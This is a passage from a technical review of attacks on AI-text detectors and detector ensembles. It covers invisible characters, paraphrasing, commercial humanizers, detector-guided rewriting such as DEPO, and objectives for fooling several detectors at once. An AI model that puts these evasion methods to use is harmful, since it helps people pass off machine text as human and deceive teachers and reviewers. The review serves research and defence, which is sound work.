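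Log-likelihood scored 95% in the table above, where RADAR scored zero, because it was flagging almost anything that contained invisible characters. This makes it a weaker backup for RADAR than it appears. The harm depends on how often honest text contains these characters. The attack inserts them so densely that few ordinary documents would resemble its output, and a defender might reasonably treat such a text as suspicious in itself.

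The problem is more serious for alterations that honest writers do make. After back-translation, all seven likelihood detectors caught 9% or less of the machine texts on DetectRL. RADAR's rate went from 41% to 43%, but it also flagged 37% of the human texts that had gone through the same translation, and its two-sided AUROC was 0.55. It was mostly detecting the translation, which makes it a poor complement to the other detectors. A person who drafts in one language and translates the draft by machine would face a similar risk of being falsely flagged.

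A defender can reverse most character tricks before running any detector. Shill and Nandi's cleaning step strips invisible characters, collapses repeated spaces and replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 substitutions. After cleaning, 97% of the texts with invisible characters matched the originals exactly, and every detector returned to its normal catch rate. For texts with look-alike letters, catch rates recovered to between 86% and 104% of their usual level. A larger table with 1,861 substitutions did worse because it also rewrote 15% of the unaltered RAID texts and raised the false positive rates of four detectors.

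If a defender cleans the input, the ensemble no longer needs a likelihood detector to compensate for classifiers that fail on odd characters. It still needs a detector that withstands changes of wording, because cleaning does not help against synonym swaps.

### Paraphrasing from 2023 to 2026

Paraphrasing is the most studied change of wording, and its effect on detectors has shifted over time. Krishna and colleagues trained DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, on different translations of the same novels. It can rewrite whole paragraphs and reorder their content, and the user can set how much it changes. Even in 2023, DIPPER affected detectors differently. On text from GPT-2, its strongest setting cut the catch rate of GPTZero, a commercial detector, from 13.9% to 1.2%, and that of OpenAI's classifier from 21.6% to 14.8%. RankGen's catch rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%.

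Attackers could also paraphrase repeatedly. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that trained detectors lost some accuracy with each round but held up better than other kinds. The detection rate of OpenAI's larger classifier fell from 100% to about 92% at a 1% false positive rate. A defence that looks up submitted text in a database of past AI outputs caught almost everything after one round but under 60% after five. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors and found that they performed better on machine text that a model had paraphrased repeatedly than on human text that a model had paraphrased.

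By 2026, a single pass of DIPPER had become much less effective at evading detectors. In Shill and Nandi's RAID sample, it raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors. At 1% FPR, all nine caught fewer texts after the paraphrase, but the losses were often small. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68%, although its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. On DetectRL, five of the nine caught more text at 1% FPR after the paraphrase, including RADAR, whose detection rate rose from 41% to 55%. Similarly, when Baidya and colleagues had a small language model lightly reword ChatGPT's answers, no detector's AUROC fell on either of two question-and-answer collections.

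The likely reason is that a paraphraser is a language model and leaves its own traces on the text. This applies to paraphrasing without feedback, but the attack is much stronger when a detector's score guides the rewriting, as in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025).

### Commercial rewriting tools

Companies that sell humanizing tools presumably design them to evade detectors, but a user who runs a text through one without checking the result is still making a fixed attack on the reader's ensemble. These tools provide the clearest evidence against relying on a diversity of detectors.

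Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, combined a RoBERTa classifier, Binoculars and five features of writing style. These come from three different families, so the ensemble has the recommended diversity. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, turned their outputs into a verdict. They then ran 201 machine texts through a commercial tool and tested each combination again. The figures are F1 scores.

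| Combination | Undisguised text | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Style features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| Style + Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa + Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

On undisguised text, the full ensemble beat its best member by 0.047. After the rewriting, it beat the style features by 0.003. Adding Binoculars to the style features improved performance greatly before the attack but reduced it afterward, probably because the random forest had learned from undisguised text to rely on a score that the rewriting then pushed in the wrong direction.

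The two columns come from different texts, so the drop between them combines the effects of the tool and the sample. The undisguised results are from a large contest test set, while the others are from the 201 rewritten texts and 201 human ones. Scores within the last column are comparable, but on 402 texts a difference of 0.003 is indistinguishable from zero. Those scores are also poor, since a program that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.667 on a set that is half machine text. The paper describes RoBERTa as almost unaffected, but the detector's F1 fell by 0.099.

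Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each of 642 published abstracts, then ran those versions through a commercial rewriting tool. Before rewriting, Pangram caught 81% to 87% of the versions and GPTZero caught 56% to 62%, depending on the period the abstracts came from. After rewriting, each detector missed at least 96%.

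Karr and colleagues did not combine the two detectors, but their figures put an upper limit on what a combination could catch. An "any" rule, which flags a text when either detector does, has a catch rate no higher than the sum of theirs, and it reaches that limit only if they never catch the same text.

| Period of the abstracts | Pangram catches | GPTZero catches | "Any" rule catches at most |
|---|---|---|---|
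| 2013–2015 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 3.9% | 7.3% |

Even in the best case for diversity, more than 92% of the rewritten texts pass. Meanwhile, the detectors' agreement on the recent abstracts fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Someone judging the pair by agreement alone would conclude that the tool had made them more diverse.

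Karr and colleagues used a threshold of 0.50 for both detectors instead of setting each to a fixed FPR. Neither detector flagged any of the 2013–2015 originals, so a defender could have lowered the thresholds. A modest cut would have helped little with Pangram, though, because its average score on the recent rewritten texts was only 0.03 to 0.04. The team also did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some that evaded detection may have changed the content.

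The result may also be short-lived. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports scores from a public leaderboard that in October 2026 ran 33 machine texts through 11 commercial rewriting tools and then through seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability that a rewritten text was human ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 depending on the tool. The tool with the lowest average was the one that had evaded Pangram and GPTZero in the study by Karr and colleagues. The cause of the difference isn't clear, because the two tests used different genres, tool settings and detectors, and the companies behind the tool or the detectors may have updated their software in between.

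The highest figure is worse for ensembles. If seven detectors together average 0.96, each must have averaged at least about 0.7, even if the other six were completely fooled. All seven therefore leaned towards "human" on that tool's output, and the tool did not have to be designed for a particular way of combining them.

### What makes errors independent

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined QUORUM, their own ensemble for detecting AI-generated images, which combines five scores. Three scores come from versions of one design, AIDE, trained on different sets of images, and the other two come from detectors with different architectures. The team measured how often each pair of scores gave opposite verdicts on the same image. The average disagreement rate across all pairs was 0.342, and the lowest, 0.141, was between two of the AIDE versions. Retraining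 one design on new data thus produced much less disagreement than changing the design.

However, disagreement alone is not useful, because a detector that guesses will also disagree with the other detectors. QUORUM's weakest member correctly classified only 57% of 2,000 real and artificial faces, and removing it changed the ensemble's AUROC by 0.0003. Also removing the two AIDE versions that use less compute made no further difference. Only one member, the version of AIDE trained on images most like the test set, mattered much.

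Members can also fail together because they prepare the input in the same way. All three AIDE scores depend on a step that selects patches of the image. When the team supplied a single-pixel image, that step failed and all three scores went missing, along with one other. The remaining detector put the probability of an AI image at 0.019, but the combiner, which was trained without missing scores, returned 0.9985. To fix this, the team gives no verdict unless detectors with at least two different architectures return scores. No score went missing on any of the 2,080 ordinary images, so this is a constructed case, but it resembles the failures that programmers have long seen in supposedly independent software.

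On a second set, made up of 80 screenshots, neither the ensemble (AUROC 0.41) nor any single member did better than chance. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses an image, which erases the fine pixel traces that three of the five scores use. The real and artificial faces in the first set also had different compression histories, so the detectors may have relied on those differences. Singh and colleagues did not separate these two explanations or test deliberate attacks.

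In text detection, a shared language model plays the same role as shared preprocessing. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT on several language models. With Falcon-7B, which Binoculars also uses, invisible characters affected the two detectors almost identically, with one-sided AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.99. With GPT-Neo, the same Fast-DetectGPT formula gave 0.69, so the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of formula under this attack. Wang, Zhu and Chen also ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on the same Falcon models. On 38 passages of recent US government prose that 2026 models had rewritten in a stereotyped AI style, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, meaning that both tended to score the rewrites as more human than the originals.

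Running detectors on different language models adds some diversity against character tricks but does little against changes of wording. Synonym swaps lowered the AUROC of all seven likelihood detectors by 0.17 to 0.29, whichever model they ran on. After back-translation on DetectRL, the seven catch rates added up to 33%, so flagging a text when any of the seven detectors did could have caught at most 33% of the texts, at an FPR of up to 7%. Binoculars alone had caught 73% of the same texts before the translation.

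## Why an attack tuned to one detector fools others

The attacks in the last section stayed the same whatever the detector. A rewrite tuned to one detector often gets past others too, even when their designs differ. Researchers first explained why for image classifiers, where the mathematics is simpler because an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount.

### Transfer between image classifiers

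A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets more wrong. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. An attacker who can examine only a guiding classifier moves the image a small distance ε along that classifier's gradient. The loss of a held-out classifier then rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the held-out classifier's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. At zero degrees, the attack works as well as one made for the held-out classifier. At 90 degrees nothing transfers, and beyond that the attack makes the held-out classifier more confident in the right answer.

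Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and tested it on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They found that, besides the two factors in the formula, transfer also depends on how irregular the guiding classifier's loss is. If the loss is very irregular, the attacker gets stuck at a point that fools only that classifier, so simpler models usually make better guides.

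Gradients align partly because models trained on the same data learn the same features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see and a small change can reverse. To test this, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, and labelled it with that wrong class. To a person the images looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on them still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Two classifiers are likely to rely on many of the same patterns, and a change that reverses those patterns misleads both.

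*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, for two networks that recognise digits, the alterations that fooled both spanned 25 dimensions, which gave an attacker many independent ways to succeed. The boundaries where the two networks change their answers were also, on average, closer to each other than to the images, so an attacker who pushes an image well past one boundary will usually cross the other too.

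### When low alignment limits transfer

If aligned gradients cause transfer, a designer might train the members of an ensemble to have gradients at right angles. *TRS* (2021) contains a proof that this is not enough. For two models F and G, the probability that an attack fools both is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + cos(θ/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on ordinary images, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's intended wrong label on an unaltered image, and B is the largest gradient length. θ is the smallest angle between the two gradients on any input, and β measures how quickly a gradient can change from one image to a nearby one. A model with a small β is called smooth.

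If two gradients have the same length and an attacker moves halfway between their directions, each loss rises at cos(θ/2) times the rate of an attack on that model alone. Low alignment therefore slows the attack, to 71% of that rate at 90 degrees and 50% at 120 degrees, but stops it only when the gradients are exactly opposite. With five members whose gradients are all at right angles to one another, the rate is 1/√5, or 45%.

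The proof also needs smooth models, because if gradients change quickly, the angle between two models' gradients at one image is a poor guide to the angle at the next. Two decision boundaries can nearly coincide but zigzag in different directions, so that their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere. Most attacks still transfer between such models. The experiments in *TRS* show the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity classified 56.1% of images correctly after a one-step attack, while one trained for both low similarity and smoothness got 44.2%. Under a 50-step attack with half the permitted change, the first ensemble fell to 0.0% and the smooth one got 50.5%. But the smooth ensemble fell to 15.1% when the permitted change doubled.

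*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tries to give ensemble members different weaknesses by changing the features they learn. Yang and colleagues noted that earlier methods, such as spreading out the members' outputs or gradients, had not achieved this, and Tramèr and colleagues had already broken one such ensemble. DVERGE constructs images that look like one class to a person but that one member internally represents as another. It trains the other members to classify those images by their appearance, and repeats this for each member in turn. On CIFAR-10, attacks almost stopped transferring between members, and larger ensembles were harder to fool with attacks tuned to an outside model. Each member was still easy to fool by itself, so Yang and colleagues recommend also training each member on attacks against itself to defend against attackers with full access.

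### From pixels to words

These bounds do not apply directly to text because they cover changes too small for a person to notice, while a paraphrase may replace most of the words. A common text attack generates several candidate continuations or rewrites and keeps the one that the guiding detector scores as most human. Transfer then depends on whether a held-out detector ranks the candidates in a similar order.

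Suppose the two detectors' scores across the candidates have correlation ρ and roughly follow a bell curve. If selection lowers the guiding score by one standard deviation, the held-out score falls by about ρ of its own standard deviations. This correlation corresponds to cos θ in the image case, and it can be negative. The change from selection adds to any effect of the paraphrasing itself, which sometimes raises a detector's score, as the last section showed.

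The ensembles described so far mostly combine detectors that different teams built separately, and nobody trained the detectors to have different weaknesses. Any low correlation between them comes from differences in design and training data. There is good reason to expect a high correlation between likelihood detectors.

### Likelihood detectors share a statistic

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars look different on paper, but they compare the same two quantities. Let L be the average improbability of a text's actual tokens under a scoring model, and X the average improbability, under the same model, of the tokens that a second model would have predicted in their place. For a text of N tokens, and if both detectors use the same pair of models,

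Fast-DetectGPT = N(X − L)/σ

Binoculars = L/X

A Fast-DetectGPT score is above zero exactly when the Binoculars score is below one, and both mean the text is more predictable than expected. A rewrite that makes the text less predictable relative to that expectation therefore makes it look more human to both detectors.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Humanizing the Machine*. They trained a small language model to prefer passages that Fast-DetectGPT scores as human, and used it to shift a larger model's word choices as that model wrote. They used no other detector in training. The table gives each detector's AUROC before and after the attack, averaged over web text, stories and medical answers.

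| Detector | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.00 → 0.74 | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.26 |
| Binoculars | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 0.94 → 0.31 |
| Log-likelihood | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.97 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.35 |
| OpenAI's larger classifier | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

On Mixtral's text, Binoculars fell as far as the detector that guided the attack, while OpenAI's classifier barely changed. The attack also transferred within the family across subjects. When the team trained the small model on physics abstracts and tested it on humanities and social science abstracts, Binoculars still dropped from 0.83 to 0.19 on Mixtral's text.

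But a shared statistic isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's classifier computes no token probabilities, yet with Llama 3 it lost 0.26, more than Fast-DetectGPT (0.22) or Binoculars (0.14). Some other factor must also help attacks transfer between detector families.

### One guide against eight detectors

The attack in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* transfers more consistently across detector families. A language model paraphrases the text one token at a time. At each step, a guiding detector scores the text so far with each plausible next token added, and the attack keeps the token that makes the text score as most human. The attacker needs only the detector's scores, and the paraphraser needs no further training.

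The team tested eight detectors on 2,000 machine texts and 2,000 human texts from MAGE. Four are trained classifiers: the MAGE detector, RADAR, and two sizes of OpenAI's classifier, RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large. Two use token probabilities: Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which is based on how highly a language model ranks each token. The other two detect watermarks, so the team generated separate watermarked texts for them. The team used each trained classifier in turn to guide the rewriting. Averaged over all eight detectors, guided rewriting cut the TPR at 1% FPR by 81% to 88% of its original value, depending on the guide, while plain paraphrasing cut it by 30%. Excluding the guide from the average still gives reductions of about 78% to 88%.

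The table shows the percentage of machine texts that the six detectors without watermarks caught at 1% FPR.

| Rewriting | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-Base | MAGE | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | GLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.2 | 76.8 | 12.4 | 32.3 | 17.4 |
| Plain paraphrase | 9.6 | 11.9 | 61.6 | 14.0 | 32.6 | 4.9 |
| Guided by RoBERTa-Large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
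| Guided by RoBERTa-Base | 0.6 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Guided by MAGE | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Guided by RADAR | 1.3 | 0.4 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If a text is flagged whenever any of the six detectors flags it, the combination catches at most the sum of the individual detection rates in a table row, at an FPR of up to 6%. That sum is 19.0% when the attack is tuned to RoBERTa-Large and 14.7% when it is tuned to MAGE. Before the attack, MAGE alone caught 76.8% of the texts at 1% FPR. An attacker who tuned the rewriting to MAGE, a public detector, with no information about the other five would have got at least 85% of these texts past the combination.

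The effect on RADAR was smaller. Its AUROC was 0.767 before the attack and 0.768 after rewriting guided by RoBERTa-Large. A plain paraphrase raised RADAR's AUROC to 0.881 and the guidance brought it back down, so the two effects seem to have cancelled out. RADAR was trained on paraphrased text, so it probably recognises traces of the paraphraser that the other detectors miss. Its catch rate still fell from an already low 12.4% to 4.4%, so the nearly unchanged AUROC would have been little help to a defender with a strict limit on false alarms.

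### Do good detectors agree on what human writing looks like?

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* proposes that good detectors converge on the same model of human writing because they all have to avoid flagging human texts. A rewrite that passes one detector has moved towards that shared model, so it should pass the others. The paper offers this as an intuition, and its results allow several tests of it.

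Guided rewriting often pushed the AUROC well below 0.5, the value expected if the rewrites scored the same as human text, so the rewrites usually scored as more human than the human texts. RoBERTa-Large fell to 0.147 when it guided the attack on itself, and Fast-DetectGPT, which never served as a guide, ended between 0.301 and 0.480. The same changes seem to make text score as less machine-like on different detectors, but the attack continues past the scores typical of human text. A defender could in principle flag texts that score as implausibly human, although an attacker who knew this would stop earlier.

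The watermark results also count against the conjecture. A watermark detector looks only for a planted pattern and does not model human writing. Yet attacks guided by ordinary classifiers cut the detection rate for one watermark to between 11% and 13%, compared with 30% after a plain paraphrase. This is probably because the guided attack changes more of the words, which may also explain some of the transfer to other detectors.

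Predictability may account for more of the transfer. The plain paraphrases had an average perplexity of 9.3, compared with 15.0 for the human texts, and guided rewriting raised it to between 14.3 and 17.1. Whenever a detector overrides the paraphraser's preferred next token, the text becomes less predictable, and Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR both measure predictability. Choosing at random among the same candidate tokens would show how much of the transfer depends on the detector's guidance. This explanation also fits Smirnov's argument that classifiers mostly amplify a signal of predictability.

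The conjecture also implies that better detectors should make better guides, but the evidence is mixed. RoBERTa-Large, which dates from 2019, caught only 16% of the unaltered texts, yet it had the highest average reduction as a guide, 88%. MAGE caught 77% of the texts and had an average reduction of 85%. *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) supports the implication. Kumarage and colleagues learned an input that steers a language model towards text that a chosen detector labels human. They tuned it once to DetectGPT and once to a version of OpenAI's classifier that they had trained further on each generator's text. On news articles, the input tuned to the classifier evaded DetectGPT better than the input tuned to DetectGPT. They attribute this to the classifier being more accurate, and so a more informative guide. They compared only these two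 detectors, so some other difference between them could also explain the result.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the conjecture. Most of these detectors respond to a shared signal, much of it related to predictability, and that signal is easy to change. RADAR responds to this signal and to something else.

### A limit on lost meaning

How well an attack transfers also depends on how far the rewrite may drift from the original. GPT-4o rated the guided rewrites in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* between 4.45 and 4.54 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.75 for plain paraphrases, but nothing in the attack enforced a minimum. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced an attack called DEPO that does. They trained a paraphraser to

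maximise the average of 1 − P(y), subject to an average BERTScore(x, y) ≥ 0.85

where x is the original, y is the rewrite and P(y) is the guiding detector's probability that y is machine-written. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, taking context into account, and gives 1 to identical texts. During training, the penalty for lost meaning grows while the average similarity is below the limit and shrinks once it is above. Earlier attacks of this type added evasion and similarity together with fixed weights. When Wang, Shen and colleagues tried that with three different weights, all three versions ended below the limit.

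DEPO's rewrites, guided by the MAGE detector, had an average similarity of 0.857, about the same as plain paraphrases (0.854). At the detector's default threshold, 72.5% of the rewrites passed as human, compared with 3.0% of the plain paraphrases and 0.7% of the unaltered texts. With the threshold set on 10,000 human texts to give a 1% false positive rate, the shares were 95.7%, 27.6% and 7.8%. Removing the limit on changes in meaning raised the share of rewrites that passed at the default threshold to 89.5% and lowered their average similarity to 0.798.

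The attack's success depends heavily on how close the rewrite must stay to the original. On a subset of 640 texts, the MAGE detector's average probability that a rewrite was human was 0.867 with a limit of 0.80, 0.707 with a limit of 0.85, and 0.019 with the strictest limit, 0.90. Few or no evasive rewrites may exist that close to the original, or the training may have failed to find them. Either way, two teams that chose limits 0.05 apart could reach opposite conclusions about the same detector.

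A similarity of 0.85 is also less strict than it sounds. Wang, Shen and colleagues chose BERTScore because it is more sensitive to small changes of meaning than the sentence-level score used in StealthRL. On 143 sentence pairs with a deliberate error, BERTScore fell by 8.9% on average and the sentence-level score by 3.9%. But when they swapped the winner and the loser in a sentence about a match, BERTScore was still 0.92. A rewrite can therefore reverse such facts and still meet the limit, and because the limit applies to the average, individual texts can fall below it. However, a language model gave 300 of the rewrites 4.94 out of 5 for equivalence, almost the same as plain paraphrases (4.96), so gross errors were probably rare.

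### What DEPO transferred to

Wang, Shen and colleagues then tested the MAGE-tuned rewrites on four held-out detectors. For the three classifiers they used the default probability threshold of 0.5. For Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT they chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) on 500 machine texts and 500 human texts from each collection. Neither method fixes the FPR, so the results should not be read as evasion rates at the standard 1% FPR. The table gives the percentage of MAGE texts that passed as human.

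| Rewriting | MAGE | RoBERTa-Large | RADAR | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32 | 28 | 47 | 53 |
| Plain paraphrase | 3 | 47 | 26 | 74 | 74 |
| DEPO, tuned to MAGE | 73 | 58 | 36 | 92 | 91 |

The 92% for Binoculars overstates the attack's effect, since nearly half the unaltered texts already passed and a plain paraphrase raised that to 74%. Wang, Shen and colleagues also ran Binoculars on a pair of small GPT-2 models, which probably made it weaker than the version Hans and colleagues published. RAID gives clearer evidence of transfer, because Binoculars missed only 6% of the unaltered texts and Fast-DetectGPT only 3%. The MAGE-tuned attack got 85% of texts past Binoculars and 78% past Fast-DetectGPT, compared with 36% and 27% for a plain paraphrase.

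One held-out detector could still rank texts accurately. The team trained a RoBERTa classifier on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on reviews from 2020 to 2022. After the MAGE-tuned attack, 41% of the machine-written reviews passed at its default threshold, up from 3%, but its AUROC was still about 0.99, so a lower threshold should catch many of them with few added false alarms. The same rewrites got 94% past the MAGE detector and 84% past RADAR, and their average similarity to the originals was only 0.825, below the training limit. A detector trained on the kind of text at issue may add more diversity to an ensemble than another general-purpose design, at least until an attacker tunes to it.

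### Members that pull in different directions

To check whether the choice of guide matters, Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a second version of DEPO with RADAR as the guide and RAID as the training data. The table shows the percentage of RAID texts that passed as human with each version.

| Rewriting | MAGE | RoBERTa-Large | RADAR | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first test) | 0 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
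| DEPO, tuned to MAGE | 86 | 99 | 65 | 85 | 78 |
| None (second test) | 0 | 54 | 44 | 23 | 20 |
| DEPO, tuned to RADAR | 19 | 98 | 95 | 87 | 84 |

When the attack was tuned to RADAR instead of MAGE, its success against RADAR rose from 65% to 95%, and its success against MAGE fell from 86% to 19%. Part of the rise comes from the samples, because RADAR missed 10% of the unaltered texts in the MAGE-tuned test and 44% in the RADAR-tuned test. If the texts that already passed kept passing, the MAGE-tuned attack got 61% of the texts RADAR had caught past it, and the RADAR-tuned attack got 91% past. The drop against MAGE is more reliable, since MAGE caught essentially all the unaltered texts both times. The RADAR-tuned rewrites were also less similar to the originals (0.850, compared with 0.878), so a stricter limit on changes in meaning can't explain their failure against MAGE.

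MAGE and RADAR therefore look like a good pair. If a text is flagged whenever either detector flags it, at most 65% of the texts tuned against MAGE and at most 19% of those tuned against RADAR get through. When each detector is used alone, 86% of the texts tuned against MAGE get past it, and 95% of those tuned against RADAR do.

However, tuning an attack to either detector also helped it evade the other. The MAGE-tuned attack raised the share of texts that passed RADAR from 10% to 65%, and the RADAR-tuned attack raised the share that passed MAGE from 0% to 19%. In the geometric picture, the detectors' gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, so a compromise that lowers both scores should exist.

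On MAGE texts the results were less stable. Versions of the attack that used the MAGE detector as the guide, and differed mainly in how they weighed evasion against similarity, got 10% to 45% of texts past RADAR, compared with 28% for unaltered text. StealthRL, which the team re-tested on the same texts, got only 1% past it. Some rewriting clearly makes RADAR more likely to flag a text. But an attacker who could check RADAR's score would keep the version that did best.

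RADAR's resistance also depends heavily on its threshold. At the default of 0.5, it caught 72% of the unaltered MAGE texts. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* found that RADAR caught 12% of a different sample from the same collection at 1% FPR. The default threshold must therefore flag far more than 1% of human texts, and an ensemble that held RADAR to a strict false-positive limit would lose most of the protection that the DEPO figures suggest.

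Detectors with exactly opposite gradients would not help either. If every edit that lowered one score raised the other, their average would never change, and an honest writer's edits would push one detector towards a false alarm. *TRS* calls such models contradictory rather than diverse, so its training method aims for gradients at right angles instead. In a useful pair, each detector is accurate at a strict FPR, and no single rewrite can evade both without losing the original's meaning. Neither version of DEPO searched for a rewrite that evades both MAGE and RADAR, because each learned from only one detector's score.

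## Attacks tuned to several detectors at once

An attacker who tunes a rewrite to one detector has to hope that it also fools the others in the ensemble, but one who knows the whole ensemble can run every candidate rewrite through all the detectors and keep one that passes. Researchers tried this on image classifiers years before anyone tried it on text.

### Three combined defences for image classifiers

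He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences against misleading images produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each defence.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers paired the two alterations because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The specialists ensemble combines one general classifier with others that each cover only some of the classes, on the theory that no altered image will cause them all to make the same error. He and colleagues assembled the remaining combination from three published detectors of altered images that nobody had designed to work together. It flags an image if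 any of the three does.

In outline, the attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (penalty for the parts of the defence that x′ has not yet fooled)

where x is the original image and c sets the balance between the two terms. Against the specialists, the penalty is a sum over every classifier that can give the label the attacker wants. Against the three detectors, it depends on the highest of their scores, because if the highest is below the threshold, the other two are as well. The distortion is ‖x′ − x‖, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

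| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest member alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Colour photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded on every image. Compared with no defence, the combinations raised the distortion needed by 81% for the specialists and about 60% for the three detectors, but the altered images still looked almost unchanged to a person. On digits, fooling feature squeezing took only 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger component, colour reduction, alone.

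On photographs, attacks needed less distortion to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. This is odd because an image that gets past the combination will nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on colour reduction alone was therefore probably not the best one available, and all these distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

He et al. also checked how often an image tuned to one of the three detectors fooled the others. Two of the detectors were trained networks, and the third was a statistical test on the classifier's internal representations. Images tuned to either network fooled the statistical test at least 92% of the time, so the test added almost no protection. They fooled the other network only 43% to 51% of the time. Even so, the joint attack fooled all three detectors at once with a distortion of 0.18.

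### One objective for each combining rule

The same approach works on text if the attacker replaces the single detector's score with whatever the ensemble computes. For a rewrite y of a text x, with member scores sᵢ and thresholds tᵢ, the quantity the attacker minimises depends on the ensemble's rule for combining its members' results.

| Rule | The attacker minimises | Text passes when this is below |
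|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁s₁(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y) | t |
| "Any" | the largest sᵢ(y) − tᵢ | 0 |
| At least k of n | the k-th largest sᵢ(y) − tᵢ | 0 |

In each case, the rewrite must also stay close enough to x in meaning. The attacker can then keep the best of several candidates, as in the last section, or train a paraphrasing model to produce more like it, using reinforcement learning with the ensemble's score as the reward.

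An ensemble that flags a text when any member flags it can be evaded if some faithful rewrite passes every member. Low transfer between members is weak evidence that no such rewrite exists. For example, 19% of rewrites tuned against RADAR passed MAGE, but an attacker who tunes against both detectors may still easily find rewrites that pass.

A weighted average of detector scores is a poor training target for evading an ensemble that flags text whenever any one detector does, because a paraphraser can get most of the reward by fooling the easy detectors completely and ignoring the hard one.

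### Tuning to one detector at a time

Most attacks optimised against text detectors have used one detector at a time as the guide. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2, an open language model, write two continuations of the same opening words, and trained it to prefer the one a detector scored as more human. A penalty kept the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The attack changes how the model itself writes, so there is no source text whose meaning it must preserve, and they measured fluency instead.

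Tuning worked well against the detector it targeted. Tuning to OpenAI's larger classifier, RoBERTa-Large, cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 with almost no loss of fluency by the paper's measures. In a test on creative writing, the commercial detector Originality.ai caught 89% of the original model's texts at 1% FPR, 32% after one round of tuning, and 23% after a second round starting from the tuned model. Human judges comparing pairs of web-text continuations preferred the untuned model's writing to that of a model tuned to Originality.ai 61% of the time, so the tuning did reduce quality somewhat.

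Nicks and colleagues tested each tuned model against all the detectors, but never tuned one to a combined score. The table shows AUROC for three of their six public guides. Log rank uses how highly a language model ranks each token. DetectLLM, like DetectGPT, measures how a text's score changes when small parts are reworded.

| Detector | Untuned | Tuned to RoBERTa-Large | Tuned to log rank | Tuned to DetectGPT |
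|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
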